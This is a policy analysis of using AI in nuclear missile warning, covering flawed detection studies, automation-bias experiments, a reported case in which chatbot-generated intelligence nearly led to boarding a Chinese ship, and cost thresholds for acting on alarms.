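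Storing the live sensor data would let evaluators test each new version on several years of past data before it entered service and check whether it had become worse at anything. They would need to keep some of the data secret from the developers, who could otherwise adjust each version until it passed.

Hruby and Miller wanted this kind of checking to continue after deployment and wrote in 2021 that methods for testing military AI were still at a very early stage. Ordinary software has the same problem to a lesser degree. The existing system's older record no longer fully describes it, because Space Operations Command accepted new FORGE software for it in September 2025.

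### A comparison without data

*Enhancing Ballistic Missile Defence* (Rahman, 2025, *Journal of Defence Studies*) claims to have compared AI and semi-automated systems directly. It concludes that missile defence with AI is faster, intercepts more missiles and has a much lower rate of false positives. It gives the probability of seeing so large a difference in false positives by chance as about 9 in 10^109.

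None of the data come from a real system. Rahman chose the inputs himself and says so:

| Assumed input | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| False negative rate | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Prediction accuracy | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Interception success rate | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The system with AI starts with the higher false positive rate, yet Rahman reports a much lower rate for it in the results. He does not explain the reversal. The swapped labels for false positives and false negatives in his summary table can't explain it either, because the AI system has the higher figure for both.

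The inputs also contradict one another. A system's accuracy is a weighted average of how often it is right about threats and how often it is right about harmless objects. With AI, those rates are 80% and 50%, so accuracy can't be 90%. Without AI, they are 90% and 85%, so accuracy can't be 70%.

The statistical test does not make the argument sound. A t-test divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference, and a researcher who simulates the data can make that uncertainty as small as they like by generating more. Four times as many simulated results would roughly double the t-statistic without adding any information about missiles.

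Rahman also simulates 100 missiles fired at each system, assuming that the AI system stops each missile with a probability of 0.8 and the other system with a probability of 0.5. In the simulation, the AI system intercepts 70 missiles and the other system intercepts 55. The AI system does better because Rahman assumed a higher probability for it, but with a probability of 0.8, it should intercept 70 or fewer only about 1% of the time.

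The article therefore doesn't show whether AI reduces false alarms. It is also about shooting down missiles in an area 500 kilometres across, which is a different task from warning of an intercontinental attack.

### Tests on simulated images

Research on launch detection is more careful, but it has similar trouble getting data. Stumpp, Byrne and George (2023) explain in *Point-Source Target Detection and Localization in Single-Frame Infrared Imagery* that no real satellite data for this task are publicly available. They used an Air Force Institute of Technology simulator and tested several neural networks on 161,000 images, chosen to include many faint targets. The networks consistently detected more than 80% of the targets with few false alarms.

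A system that misses the missile in one image in five could miss fewer than one launch in five, because a booster burns for minutes and a satellite has many chances to see it. If each image gave an independent 80% chance of detection, the system would miss the missile in five images in a row only about 0.03% of the time. But a cloud that hides the missile in one image will probably hide it in the next. Each image in the study contained exactly one target, so the study provides no evidence about mass attacks.

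More recent work has higher scores. *Infrared Temporal Differential Perception for Space-Based Aerial Targets* (2025), from a Shanghai institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reports a detection rate of 99.31% and a false alarm rate of about 0.00002. It also uses simulated data, and its targets are aircraft-like objects in flight rather than missile launches.

A false alarm rate this small can still produce many false alarms. Researchers in this field often count them per pixel. On that basis, a sensor producing images of 128 by 128 pixels would register about one false pixel in every three images, or about 28,000 a day if it took one image a second. Later processing would remove nearly all of them. Fraunhofer's algorithms, for example, look for a hotspot that stays visible across successive images. The published rate does not measure how many false alarms would still reach an officer.

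*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) calculates that, with the false alarm probability set at one in a million, a satellite at the usual height would detect an intercontinental missile's burning rocket almost every time, because the rocket's signal would be 780,000 times stronger than the sensor's noise. This is good evidence that noise will rarely hide such a missile. It doesn't help with the harder problem of telling the rocket from a fire or a reflection, which may also be far brighter than the noise.

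Other fields offer better examples of how to report errors. *GW-FALCON* (2026), a study of early warning for gravitational waves, gives false alarms per day as well as the usual classifier scores. Its false alarm rate for high-confidence alerts is roughly 0.01 to 0.1 a day, or 4 to 37 a year, which would be low for astronomy but alarmingly high for alerts that led to a threat assessment conference. *Comparing a gradient boosting algorithm to the GOES FDC for wildfire detection* (2026) aims to improve on both the detection and false alarm rates of the fire-detection product already used with American weather satellites. No public study makes a similar comparison between a trained model and the missile warning system in service.

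Governments may have much better results that they keep secret. Researchers at the engineering university of China's Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles, published *Spatio-Temporal Residual Attention Network for Satellite-Based Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025). So at least some of the people doing this work are at institutions that might have access to real launch data.

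### What a fair comparison would have to report

A fair comparison would need at least the following figures for both the new system and the existing one:

- The number of false alarms per year at each stage, from sensor tracks to conferences, with the total observation time and the rule for counting repeated alerts as one alarm.
- The share of harmless events that each system reported as missiles.
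- The number of known launches and how many each system missed, listed by missile type, with the source that established that each launch took place.
- The time from launch to report, including the slowest cases, and the number of warnings that came too late to use.
- Both error rates at the threshold that officers would use, and at several stricter and looser ones.
- Separate results for missile types left out of training, for simulated mass attacks and for faults deliberately introduced into the computers.
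- How often both systems made the same error, and how often a satellite error coincided with a radar error.
- For each level of confidence that the system reports, the share of those reports that were correct.
- The 95% limits on every rate, based on the number of independent cases rather than the number of images.
- The software version tested, the date of its last retraining and any result that became worse afterwards.

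## Whether operators would catch an AI system's mistakes

Tests of warning software leave out the people who receive its alarms. In every serious false alarm on record, people rejected the false data before it caused irreversible harm, and Brown expected that they always would. Whether an AI system would be safer therefore depends partly on whether people would reject its false alarms too.

The share of false alarms that later checks miss (the uncaught share) depends on the people, displays and rules as well as the detector. Suppose a warning officer, a display conference and a threat assessment conference review each alarm in turn, and each fails to recognise one false alarm in ten. If the three judge independently, the uncaught share is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If the two conferences know only what the warning officer told them, they will usually agree with the officer, and the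 uncaught share rises towards one in ten.

Anyone who measures the uncaught share also has to measure how often people reject true warnings, because an officer who dismissed every alarm would have an uncaught share of zero.

### What a person needs to catch an error

Officers caught the June 1980 errors because they could see data that had not passed through the faulty chip. Without independent evidence, an operator can only judge whether an alarm looks plausible, and a trained model's errors may well look plausible.

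Knowing how the machine fails also helps operators catch its mistakes. Petrov knew that his satellite system was new and prone to false alarms. Operators would learn how a trained model tends to fail too, but each retraining could change that, so experience with an earlier version might mislead them.

Operators can have good evidence of a mistake and still fail to act on it in time. In December 2024, the crew of the USS Gettysburg, an American cruiser, mistook a US Navy jet for an anti-ship missile and shot it down. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes how a legal officer with the carrier group noticed that a supposed missile now had a friendly track. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, about a third of the time that leaders might have to respond to an intercontinental missile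 attack. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Navy investigators found the ship's captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it.

Operators also need the authority to act on their doubts. In June 1980 SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, so he could not have kept their engines off, whatever his doubts about the warning. With an AI system, the pressure to accept a warning might be less formal. An officer who overrules a model with a record of 99.9% accuracy, and turns out to be wrong, will have a hard time justifying the decision.

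### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other available evidence. It can lead people to act on a wrong alert or to do nothing because no alert came. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

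People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Harder rounds raised the chance of switching by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by less than two points.

These differences are modest, and switching is not always a mistake. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would give 50%, and someone who can barely do a task has good reason to take advice on it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whose advice people take than of whether a competent operator would give up a correct judgment.

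In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same exercise to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians.

| Share of rounds in which people changed their answer | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
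| All advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Adviser described as extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives overall rates of 14% and 23%, about twice as high, so the gap between the groups is more reliable than either rate. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and better at matching their trust to the system.

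The lower half of the table supports this only in part. Cadets sensibly gave more weight to advisers that had supposedly passed more tests. But the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the description, so the cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch for an adviser that was no better. Operators would give the same extra trust to a warning system that had passed years of tests, even when it encountered a missile unlike any in those tests.

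The study also gives a rough idea of how often people accept a machine's error that they could have caught. In 1,592 of the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, civilians switched to a wrong AI answer 9% of the time. That is about the number of rounds one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, right or wrong. If the advice was wrong in half of them, civilians accepted wrong advice about 18% of the time. An uncaught share of 18% would be terrible for a missile warning system, but these were untrained people who had a few seconds and nobody to consult.

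Stronger evidence about serving personnel comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Conflict Resolution that tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of an AI system the military uses to choose targets. According to its abstract, which appears in *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, the personnel showed strong algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's advice reduced the aversion.

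If stakes make people more cautious, officers should be very slow to believe an AI that reports a nuclear attack. That would lower the share of its mistakes that go uncaught, but it would also make officers slower to believe a true warning. The comparison is also weaker for a filter that discards tracks as harmless, because accepting its judgment means doing nothing, which feels less dangerous than ordering a strike. Kahn and colleagues note that people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action.

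Explanations also have an ambiguous effect, because people who receive one may accept more good advice, more bad advice or both. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the best designs prompt users to check the answer themselves, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding.

### How far the results carry over

In 2023 Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of civilians by arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft and that there was no reason to expect the public to do it differently. The West Point cadets did behave differently, which undermines this defence. Skill may explain much of the gap. The cadets also knew more about AI, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians.

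Cadets are an imperfect substitute for warning officers too. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", although he thinks the study shows that training against automation bias could work. Warning crews practise together on one system for months and can call other command posts. They also work nights and make decisions with far greater consequences than a survey can reproduce.

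The studies therefore support the fairly limited claim that people have no fixed tendency to trust or distrust machines, and that training, skill and stakes can all change how much they trust them. This is good news for governments willing to train their crews, but the findings don't provide an estimate of the share of an AI system's mistakes that operators would miss in missile warning.

### A system that is almost always right

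The advice in the aircraft experiments was also wrong about half the time, while a good missile-warning classifier would almost never be wrong about a track. That probably makes the classifier's errors harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reports that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

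An operator might rarely see an AI system make an error. The Space Force's figure is about 217 potential missile events a day. If a classifier mislabelled one event in 10,000, it would make a mistake about every 46 days. Over two years, an operator on duty for a quarter of the week would see about four errors among some 40,000 labels, and most of those errors would be harmless.

People are also bad at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Missile crews have better displays and more training, but an operator who checks a classifier's discarded tracks for a real launch would be looking for something much rarer than one in 100.

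The classifier may be right about almost every track, so warning officers would learn to trust it. Senior commanders, who get involved later in the warning process, would learn to doubt its alarms, because almost every alarm that reaches a threat assessment conference in peacetime is false.

Repeated false alarms can make people stop responding. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students alarms that were right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most responded about as often as the alarms were right. Commanders who followed that pattern would ignore nearly every alarm in a calm year, but would respond more often as a better detector made alarms more reliable. A better detector could therefore raise the share of errors that commanders fail to catch, even if it made no new kinds of error.

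However, professionals do not always behave like this. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens et al., 2009) examined collision warnings at US control centres. Nearly half the alerts were false, but the researchers found no clear sign that false alerts made controllers ignore real ones. Controllers could see the aircraft on their own radar screens, so they did not have to judge the alert by itself. This is another reason to keep the sensor data in front of warning officers.

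Weapons are rare in real baggage, so airports add images of fake ones to the X-rays of real bags to give screeners more to find. Warning crews could practise in a similar way with deliberately wrong AI labels, which would also show how often they miss such errors. By the rule of three, a crew would have to catch 300 of these errors in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them. The exercises would have to stay off the live system, because in November 1979 a training scenario entered NORAD's live warning system and caused a false alarm of a Soviet missile attack.

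### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the claim had come from a chatbot's mistake.

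A special operations analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the error.

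The account rests on four unnamed sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also notes. Only some of them confirmed each detail. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. Lillis and Cohen could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. One source said the report "almost started a war", but whether that is true depends on how China would have responded to a boarding.

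The case concerned intelligence analysis, not missile warning, so it is weak evidence about a classifier that sorts infrared tracks. It is more relevant to a general model that drafts assessments for a conference. The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because it put a doubtful conclusion into a format that officers were used to trusting. People later in the process received the conclusion without the evidence, as in the example of three checks where the later ones are based only on the result of the first.

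People did catch this error, but nobody has explained what made officials look again. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that there is no information on what checks the report passed before it reached the people planning the operation. Those planners could also have postponed the boarding while they checked, whereas operators warned of an incoming missile would have to decide before it arrived.

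In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) stresses that all this happened under direct human supervision. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues generally that the main danger of military AI is users' over-reliance on it, rather than the machine's autonomy. The ship case is a good example, but it can't show how common the problem is. One of CNN's sources said that such errors had not been isolated. However, more than 1.3 million personnel have used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service, and no public figures show how many of their AI-assisted reports were right.

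Several of CNN's sources thought that young analysts were especially likely to trust AI uncritically. The West Point cadets belong to the same generation but were more sceptical than civilians their age that AI is more accurate than people. If both observations are right, training may affect trust in AI more than age does.

### People make such mistakes without AI

A fair comparison would measure AI against real officers, who are not always alert and may have little time to think. The Oregon radar alarm came at 4 a.m. and the June 1980 alarm at 2:26 a.m. People also cause false alarms, as a Soviet radar commander did in 1978 and someone at NORAD may have done in November 1979.

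Military operators have trusted machines both too much and too little. Horowitz and Kahn describe how faults in the American Patriot missile system's tracking and identification contributed to two accidental attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003, which killed three people. Standard practice had been to rely on the automated settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

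In a more recent case, many critics were quick to suspect that AI had chosen the target after an American missile hit an Iranian school in early 2026. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not share data. Software that brought the note to the planners' attention might have prevented the strike.

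These cases are a good argument for using AI to check people's work. Suppose officers fail to recognise one false alarm in 100, and an AI adviser with its own connection to the sensors independently fails to recognise one in ten. Together they would miss one in 1,000. If the officers relaxed because of the adviser and began to miss one in 20, the combined figure would be one in 200, still half the officers' original rate. The adviser would stop helping only if the officers became ten times worse and missed one in ten.

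That is a generous margin, but it depends on the adviser's mistakes being unrelated to the officers'. If the adviser is most persuasive when it is wrong, or the officers look only at what it shows them, the two figures can't be multiplied. The same AI would also be much less useful as a replacement for a human check than as an addition to one.

### Promises of human control

Governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but mostly at the last step, when the weapons would be used. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

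Neither commitment prevents a model from discarding satellite tracks, combining sensor reports or generating a report to a conference that an attack is probably real. A president could keep both commitments by making the decision personally, but still base it on an assessment that no person had checked.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration went further and promised to keep a person "in the loop" for actions critical to both informing and carrying out the president's decision. This could cover warning, but it was policy, not law, and it didn't specify which actions were critical. An officer who approves a model's summary is in the loop even if he cannot see the radar data.

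Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It urges states to train personnel to understand what their AI systems can and can't do, and to reduce the risk of automation bias. But it applies to military AI in general and sets no standard that a warning crew would have to meet. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from IAPS, a policy institute in Washington, similarly finds that law and policy have not kept up with AI that advises military decision-makers.

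A promise that covered assessment would have to be more specific. For example, a government could forbid officers to move an alarm from one conference to the next on a model's judgment alone, and require someone in each conference to see the separate sensor reports first. Rivals could not easily verify that a country followed such a rule, but the country would have reason to adopt it even if no other did, because it would be the first to suffer from its own false alarm.

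## How to weigh a false alarm against a missed attack

Officers have to act on alarms they only half believe. How sure they should be before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and wrongly firing a missile would do far more harm than wrongly starting a bomber's engines.

In *The strategy of conflict*, the economist and influential nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling (1980) described the two possible mistakes as taking an attacking plane for a seagull and taking a seagull for an attacking plane. He accepted that more money and ingenuity could presumably make both mistakes rarer, but for any given budget someone has to decide which mistake to risk more often.

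### The action rule

Let p be the posterior probability that an attack is real. Two costs then matter:

- F is the cost of acting on a false alarm, meaning how much worse things turn out than if nobody had acted.
- M is the cost of failing to act in a real attack, meaning how much worse things turn out than if someone had acted.

M is only the part of the attack's damage that acting would have prevented, so it is zero if acting would prevent nothing, however severe the attack is.

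Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and holding back has an expected cost of pM. Acting is therefore better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the answer, so any unit will do. The costs in this table are invented.

| Action | F | M | Act when the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start bomber engines | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
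| Launch missiles | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |

Each row of the table has its own unit, so numbers in different rows can't be compared. Starting the engines by mistake wastes fuel and disturbs the crews, while failing to start them in a real attack could leave the bombers trapped on the ground. Launching by mistake starts a nuclear war. Failing to launch in a real attack does much less harm than that if submarines can still retaliate afterwards, because riding out the attack then adds little to the losses.

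In the earlier worked example, a serious alarm in a calm year had about a 1 in 2,700 chance (0.04%) of being real. That probability is high enough to justify starting the engines but far too low to justify launching. In a crisis month, when a second, fully independent sensor agrees, the probability under the present system is 98%, still just below the threshold for launching.

Starting engines on a false alarm in 1980 seems to have done little harm. Brown told President Carter that crews often practised the procedure in training. Occasional false starts were a consequence of giving up constant airborne alert, a much more expensive precaution.

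SAC's rule of alerting its bombers on any indication was still too loose. On 3 June 1980, its display showed missiles that no sensor had detected. In the worked example, if a working second sensor fails to confirm an alarm in a calm year, the chance that the alarm is real is about 1 in 54,000, which is below even the 0.01% threshold. SAC's later rule, to wait for NORAD's confidence or supporting sensor data, fits the calculation better.

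No single alarm threshold works for both launching weapons and getting bombers off the ground. If a system sounded its only alarm at a 0.01% probability of attack, a leader who treated that alarm as grounds for launching would almost always be wrong. If it waited for 99%, the bombers might not take off in time. It is better for the system to report the strength of the evidence and let each user apply a separate threshold.

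If a classifier hides doubtful tracks, nobody can take precautions against them, such as starting an engine. Its threshold for showing a track therefore has to be low enough to include any track that would justify the least disruptive precaution, even if operators then have to review more false tracks.

### Warning for troops abroad

The United States already accepts more false reports to gain time when it warns its troops abroad. But according to Hayes, Strategic Command's 2011 rules leave "little room for error" in warnings of an attack on North America.

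The action rule explains the difference. Theatre warning mainly helps troops protect themselves, for example by taking shelter. If an unnecessary trip to the shelter does 1 unit of harm and being caught in the open does 1,000, troops should take cover whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 0.1%. A short flight time strengthens the case for warning them quickly, because even a perfectly accurate report is useless if it arrives after the missile.

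A false theatre report is also easy to withdraw, whereas a launched ballistic missile cannot be recalled. Under the procedure in U.S. Strategic Command's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), the unit that released the report says "cancel" three times on the conference call. The Missile Warning Center then polls the other reporting units, announces the cancellation, and checks that everyone has heard it. Troops can leave their shelters a few minutes later.

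Where false reports do little harm, it is reasonable to treat a missed launch as "mission failure" and a false report only as an error to cancel. The same standard would give a bad incentive to crews whose reports could contribute to a nuclear launch.

Strategic Command has changed what it counts as a false report. In the 2004 directive, a report was false if it failed the release criteria and the event never happened. Under the 2011 rules that Hayes quotes, either condition is enough. The same performance could therefore produce more false reports under the later rules, so comparing a new system with old records could be misleading.

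Because theatre and strategic warning share equipment, a report can end up in the wrong category. The 2011 rules list "event mistyping" as an error and call correct typing critical, because the assigned type prompts actions at the operational and strategic levels. Hayes fears that a centralised warning system could quickly amplify a regional event. He gives no example of this, but with two thresholds, officers who expect nearly unambiguous information might receive a report that a crew released on the looser one.

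Developers could make a similar mistake with a trained model. They might tune a classifier on the thousands of short-range launches from recent wars so that it misses as few as possible. If they then used it for strategic warning without changing the threshold, they would be applying a tradeoff between false alarms and missed attacks that commanders chose for troops near a shelter.

### When to warn and when to wait

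The action rule compares acting now with not acting at all, but officers can often wait for more evidence. The model in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, by David Blum and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, deals with this choice in four steps:

1. The analyst estimates the facts that will stay fixed during the crisis, such as the enemy's target and how urgently the enemy is moving.
2. As signals arrive, she updates the probability of each possible stage of the attack, allowing for unreliable sources and for several signals that come from the same source.
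3. She projects those stages forward to estimate when an attack might come.
4. She compares the cost of warning now with the cost of warning later.

With the mathematics simplified to one target, the expected cost of warning at a given time is

q + v × P

where q is the cost of the alert, v is the loss from an attack without enough warning, and P is the probability that the attack will come too soon for the response to work. Waiting makes P larger, but it brings new signals and puts off the cost of the alert. If the cheapest time to warn is now, the analyst warns. Otherwise she waits for the next signal and repeats the calculation.

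Blum and Paté-Cornell applied this model to the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. American intelligence had last intercepted radio signals from the Japanese carriers on 26 November. Naval intelligence took the silence that followed to mean the carriers were in their home ports. The model treats silence as evidence of the carriers' location, because silence was more likely in some parts of the Pacific than in others.

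The model initially gave Manila Bay an 86% chance of being the target and Oahu, where Pearl Harbor lies, about 10%. Every half-day of silence made an attack on Oahu slightly more likely, but even on 6 December the estimated chance of an attack there within the next week was only 2.5%. The model had nevertheless recommended on 2 December that the fleet be warned of an attack on Oahu, because Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that an alert would cause one hundred-thousandth of the loss from a surprise attack there, and the fleet needed two days' notice.

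This example shows how a warning can be right even when an attack is unlikely, but it is poor evidence that better arithmetic would have saved the fleet. With a cost of 1 for a false alarm and 100,000 for a missed attack, the action rule gives a threshold of about 0.001%, so the decision to warn at a low probability follows largely from the chosen costs. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how American commanders valued such losses. They justify the figures only by their own sense of history, and they say the decision to warn depends strongly on them.

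The model also leaves out the error that matters most in nuclear warning, which is an alert for an attack that never comes. It assumes that the attack will come eventually, so "no alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature". That was a fair assumption about war with Japan in late 1941. But a nuclear attack may never come, and responding as though one had could start the war. The model is therefore better suited to deciding when to take precautions than when to launch.

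Blum and Paté-Cornell point out that if alerts carried no penalty (q = 0), the analyst would have every reason to warn of the worst case immediately. A program that ignores the time and trust its alerts use up would be biased in the same way, so its developers would have to build in a penalty for each alert.

In the crisis-month example with the better detector, the chance of a real attack would rise from 31% to 99.8% if an independent radar also reported one, and fall to about 2% if the radar was working and reported nothing. With 20 minutes to decide, waiting for the radar does little harm and will probably settle the matter, but with no time left, it amounts to deciding not to launch.

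### Comparing two systems

A government choosing between warning systems has to add up both kinds of error over time. The expected yearly harm from a system's errors is

f × u × H + a × m × K

In the first part, which covers false alarms, f is the number of serious ones a year, u is the share of those that nobody catches, and H is the average harm from an uncaught one. In the second part, which covers missed attacks, a is the yearly rate of real attacks, m is the share the system misses or reports too late, and K is the extra harm from having no timely warning.

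In the next table, the current system's 2.7 false alarms a year come from the record of threat assessment conferences. All the other inputs are invented. For simplicity, we assume that every uncaught false alarm leads to a launch.

| System | Serious false alarms a year | Uncaught share | Expected inadvertent launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | 2.7 | 1 in 100,000 | One in about 37,000 years |
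| New system, errors harder to catch | 0.27 | 1 in 1,000 | One in about 3,700 years |
| New system at break-even | 0.27 | 1 in 10,000 | One in about 37,000 years |

The system in the second row has ten times fewer false alarms but ten times the risk of an inadvertent launch, because the share of false alarms that go uncaught is a hundred times higher. If a new system misses the same share of attacks as the old one, it is safer only if false alarms fall by a larger factor than the uncaught share rises.

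The service record is too short to show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 false alarms go uncaught. By the rule of three, that would take 300,000 false alarms, all caught by people, or about 110,000 years at the present rate. Evaluators would have to estimate the uncaught share from exercises and from how independent the checks are.

If the new system also misses fewer attacks, it might be worth having despite the greater risk of an inadvertent launch. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and the new system in the second row cuts the share of attacks missed from 10% to 5%. It then prevents one missed attack in 20,000 years on average, but adds one inadvertent launch in about 4,100 years. It breaks even only if a missed attack does nearly five times as much harm as an inadvertent launch, which seems unlikely for a country whose forces can survive an attack.

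A new system could also make the opposite trade. Suppose it raises one-tenth as many false alarms and the share that goes uncaught stays at 1 in 100,000, but the share of attacks it misses rises from 5% to 10%. At the same attack rate, the new system is worse if a missed attack does more than about half as much harm as an inadvertent launch. If attacks are ten times rarer, it is worse only if a missed attack does more than about five times as much harm as an inadvertent launch. Two analysts who agree on how the systems perform could therefore recommend different ones if they disagree about the attack rate.

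Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, calculated both kinds of error for the whole American command system under four launch policies, ranging from launch on impact to launch on warning. For each policy, they proposed a way to find the probabilities of an accidental strike and of being unable to respond because equipment had malfunctioned or the attack had destroyed part of the forces. They described their treatment of surviving forces as very crude. But keeping the two probabilities separate is good practice because readers can then weigh the two errors differently without redoing the engineering analysis.

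### What changes the costs

A country whose forces can survive an attack and retaliate loses less by waiting, so M is small for the decision to launch and the threshold for launching rises. Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that such a force puts a country in a good position to deal with the danger of war by false alarm.

The United States and Russia have spent many billions on such forces, mainly submarines and, in Russia's case, mobile missiles. Yet both have also kept the ability to launch quickly. Late in the Cold War, about 90% of American Minuteman missiles could reportedly leave within three minutes of an authenticated order (Ford, 2010, *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*). Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, stresses that having the option to launch on warning is different from having a policy of doing so. He is right, but a leader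 who has the option must still decide within a few minutes whether to use it, and the harm the leader expects from each kind of error will influence that decision.

Ford proposes lowering M directly by improving missile defences and building command and communication systems that could survive an attack, so that a president could credibly ride it out. He thinks these measures could greatly reduce the risk of accidental war without weakening deterrence much, even if the missiles stayed on alert. The argument for sturdier command systems is convincing. Missile defence is more doubtful because it also affects the other side's costs. If Russian or Chinese leaders think American defences could stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, they have more reason to launch before impact.

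Fear of a disarming strike raises M, and war plans can create that fear. According to the National Security Archive (2019), American planners classed Soviet and Chinese nuclear command centres, air defences, and missile and air bases as "time urgent" targets. Being able to hit them as soon as warning arrived became a lasting priority. A planner who hopes to destroy enemy missiles before they launch will see a real disadvantage in waiting, even if his own submarines are safe. The targeted country also has reason to fear losing its forces and command centres.

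Precautions can also do more harm than they appear to. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examined whether two rational opponents could reason their way into war because each fears the other's fear. A rival who sees bombers being prepared as a precaution may think an attack is coming and prepare too.

This changes the threshold for the bombers. Suppose that starting the engines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of provoking a war, and that a war costs 1,000,000 on the scale where an engine start costs 1 and losing the bombers costs 10,000. The expected cost of a false start rises from 1 to 101, and the threshold rises from 0.01% to 1%. The crisis-month alarm, at 4%, would still justify starting the engines, but the calm-year alarm, at 0.04%, no longer would. Provocation is more likely in a crisis, however. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the threshold would be about 9%, and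 the crews should leave the engines off even in the crisis month.

The analysis so far assumes a fixed attack rate, but the rate may depend on the warning system. According to War on the Rocks, a national security website, launching under attack deters an enemy only if the enemy believes that a first strike would be detected and that retaliation would follow. An enemy that knows of a blind spot in a classifier could therefore be more likely to attack, and the classifier could miss the attack.

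If a known weakness in the detector raised the attack rate from 1 in 1,000 a year to 2 in 1,000, it would add one attack every thousand years, compared with one inadvertent launch every 37,000 years from the present system. But an enemy gains much less from an undetected strike if submarines will retaliate anyway, so survivable forces reduce both the temptation to exploit a weak detector and the pressure to launch early. Keeping a model's known failures secret from rivals also makes sense, even though outside experts then can't check them.

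### Objections to weighing the costs

The action rule needs only the ratio between the harms of the two errors, not an absolute score such as 1,000 for a nuclear war. Many people will find such a score absurd, and may doubt that anyone can compare millions of deaths with the loss of a country's independence, or with a few wasted hours of bomber crews' time. But every threshold implies a ratio, even if no one has written it down. A leader who would launch at 90% certainty but not at 80% is treating a mistaken launch as between four and nine times as bad as a failure to launch in a real attack.

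There may not be a correct ratio between the harm of a missed attack and the harm of a mistaken war. Someone might find the two losses impossible to rank, and then a rule that sets the threshold from that ratio can give only a range of thresholds. The rule can still expose choices that nobody would defend. If a proposed procedure makes sense only when a missed attack is a thousand times as bad as a mistaken war, its supporters should have to state that assumption.

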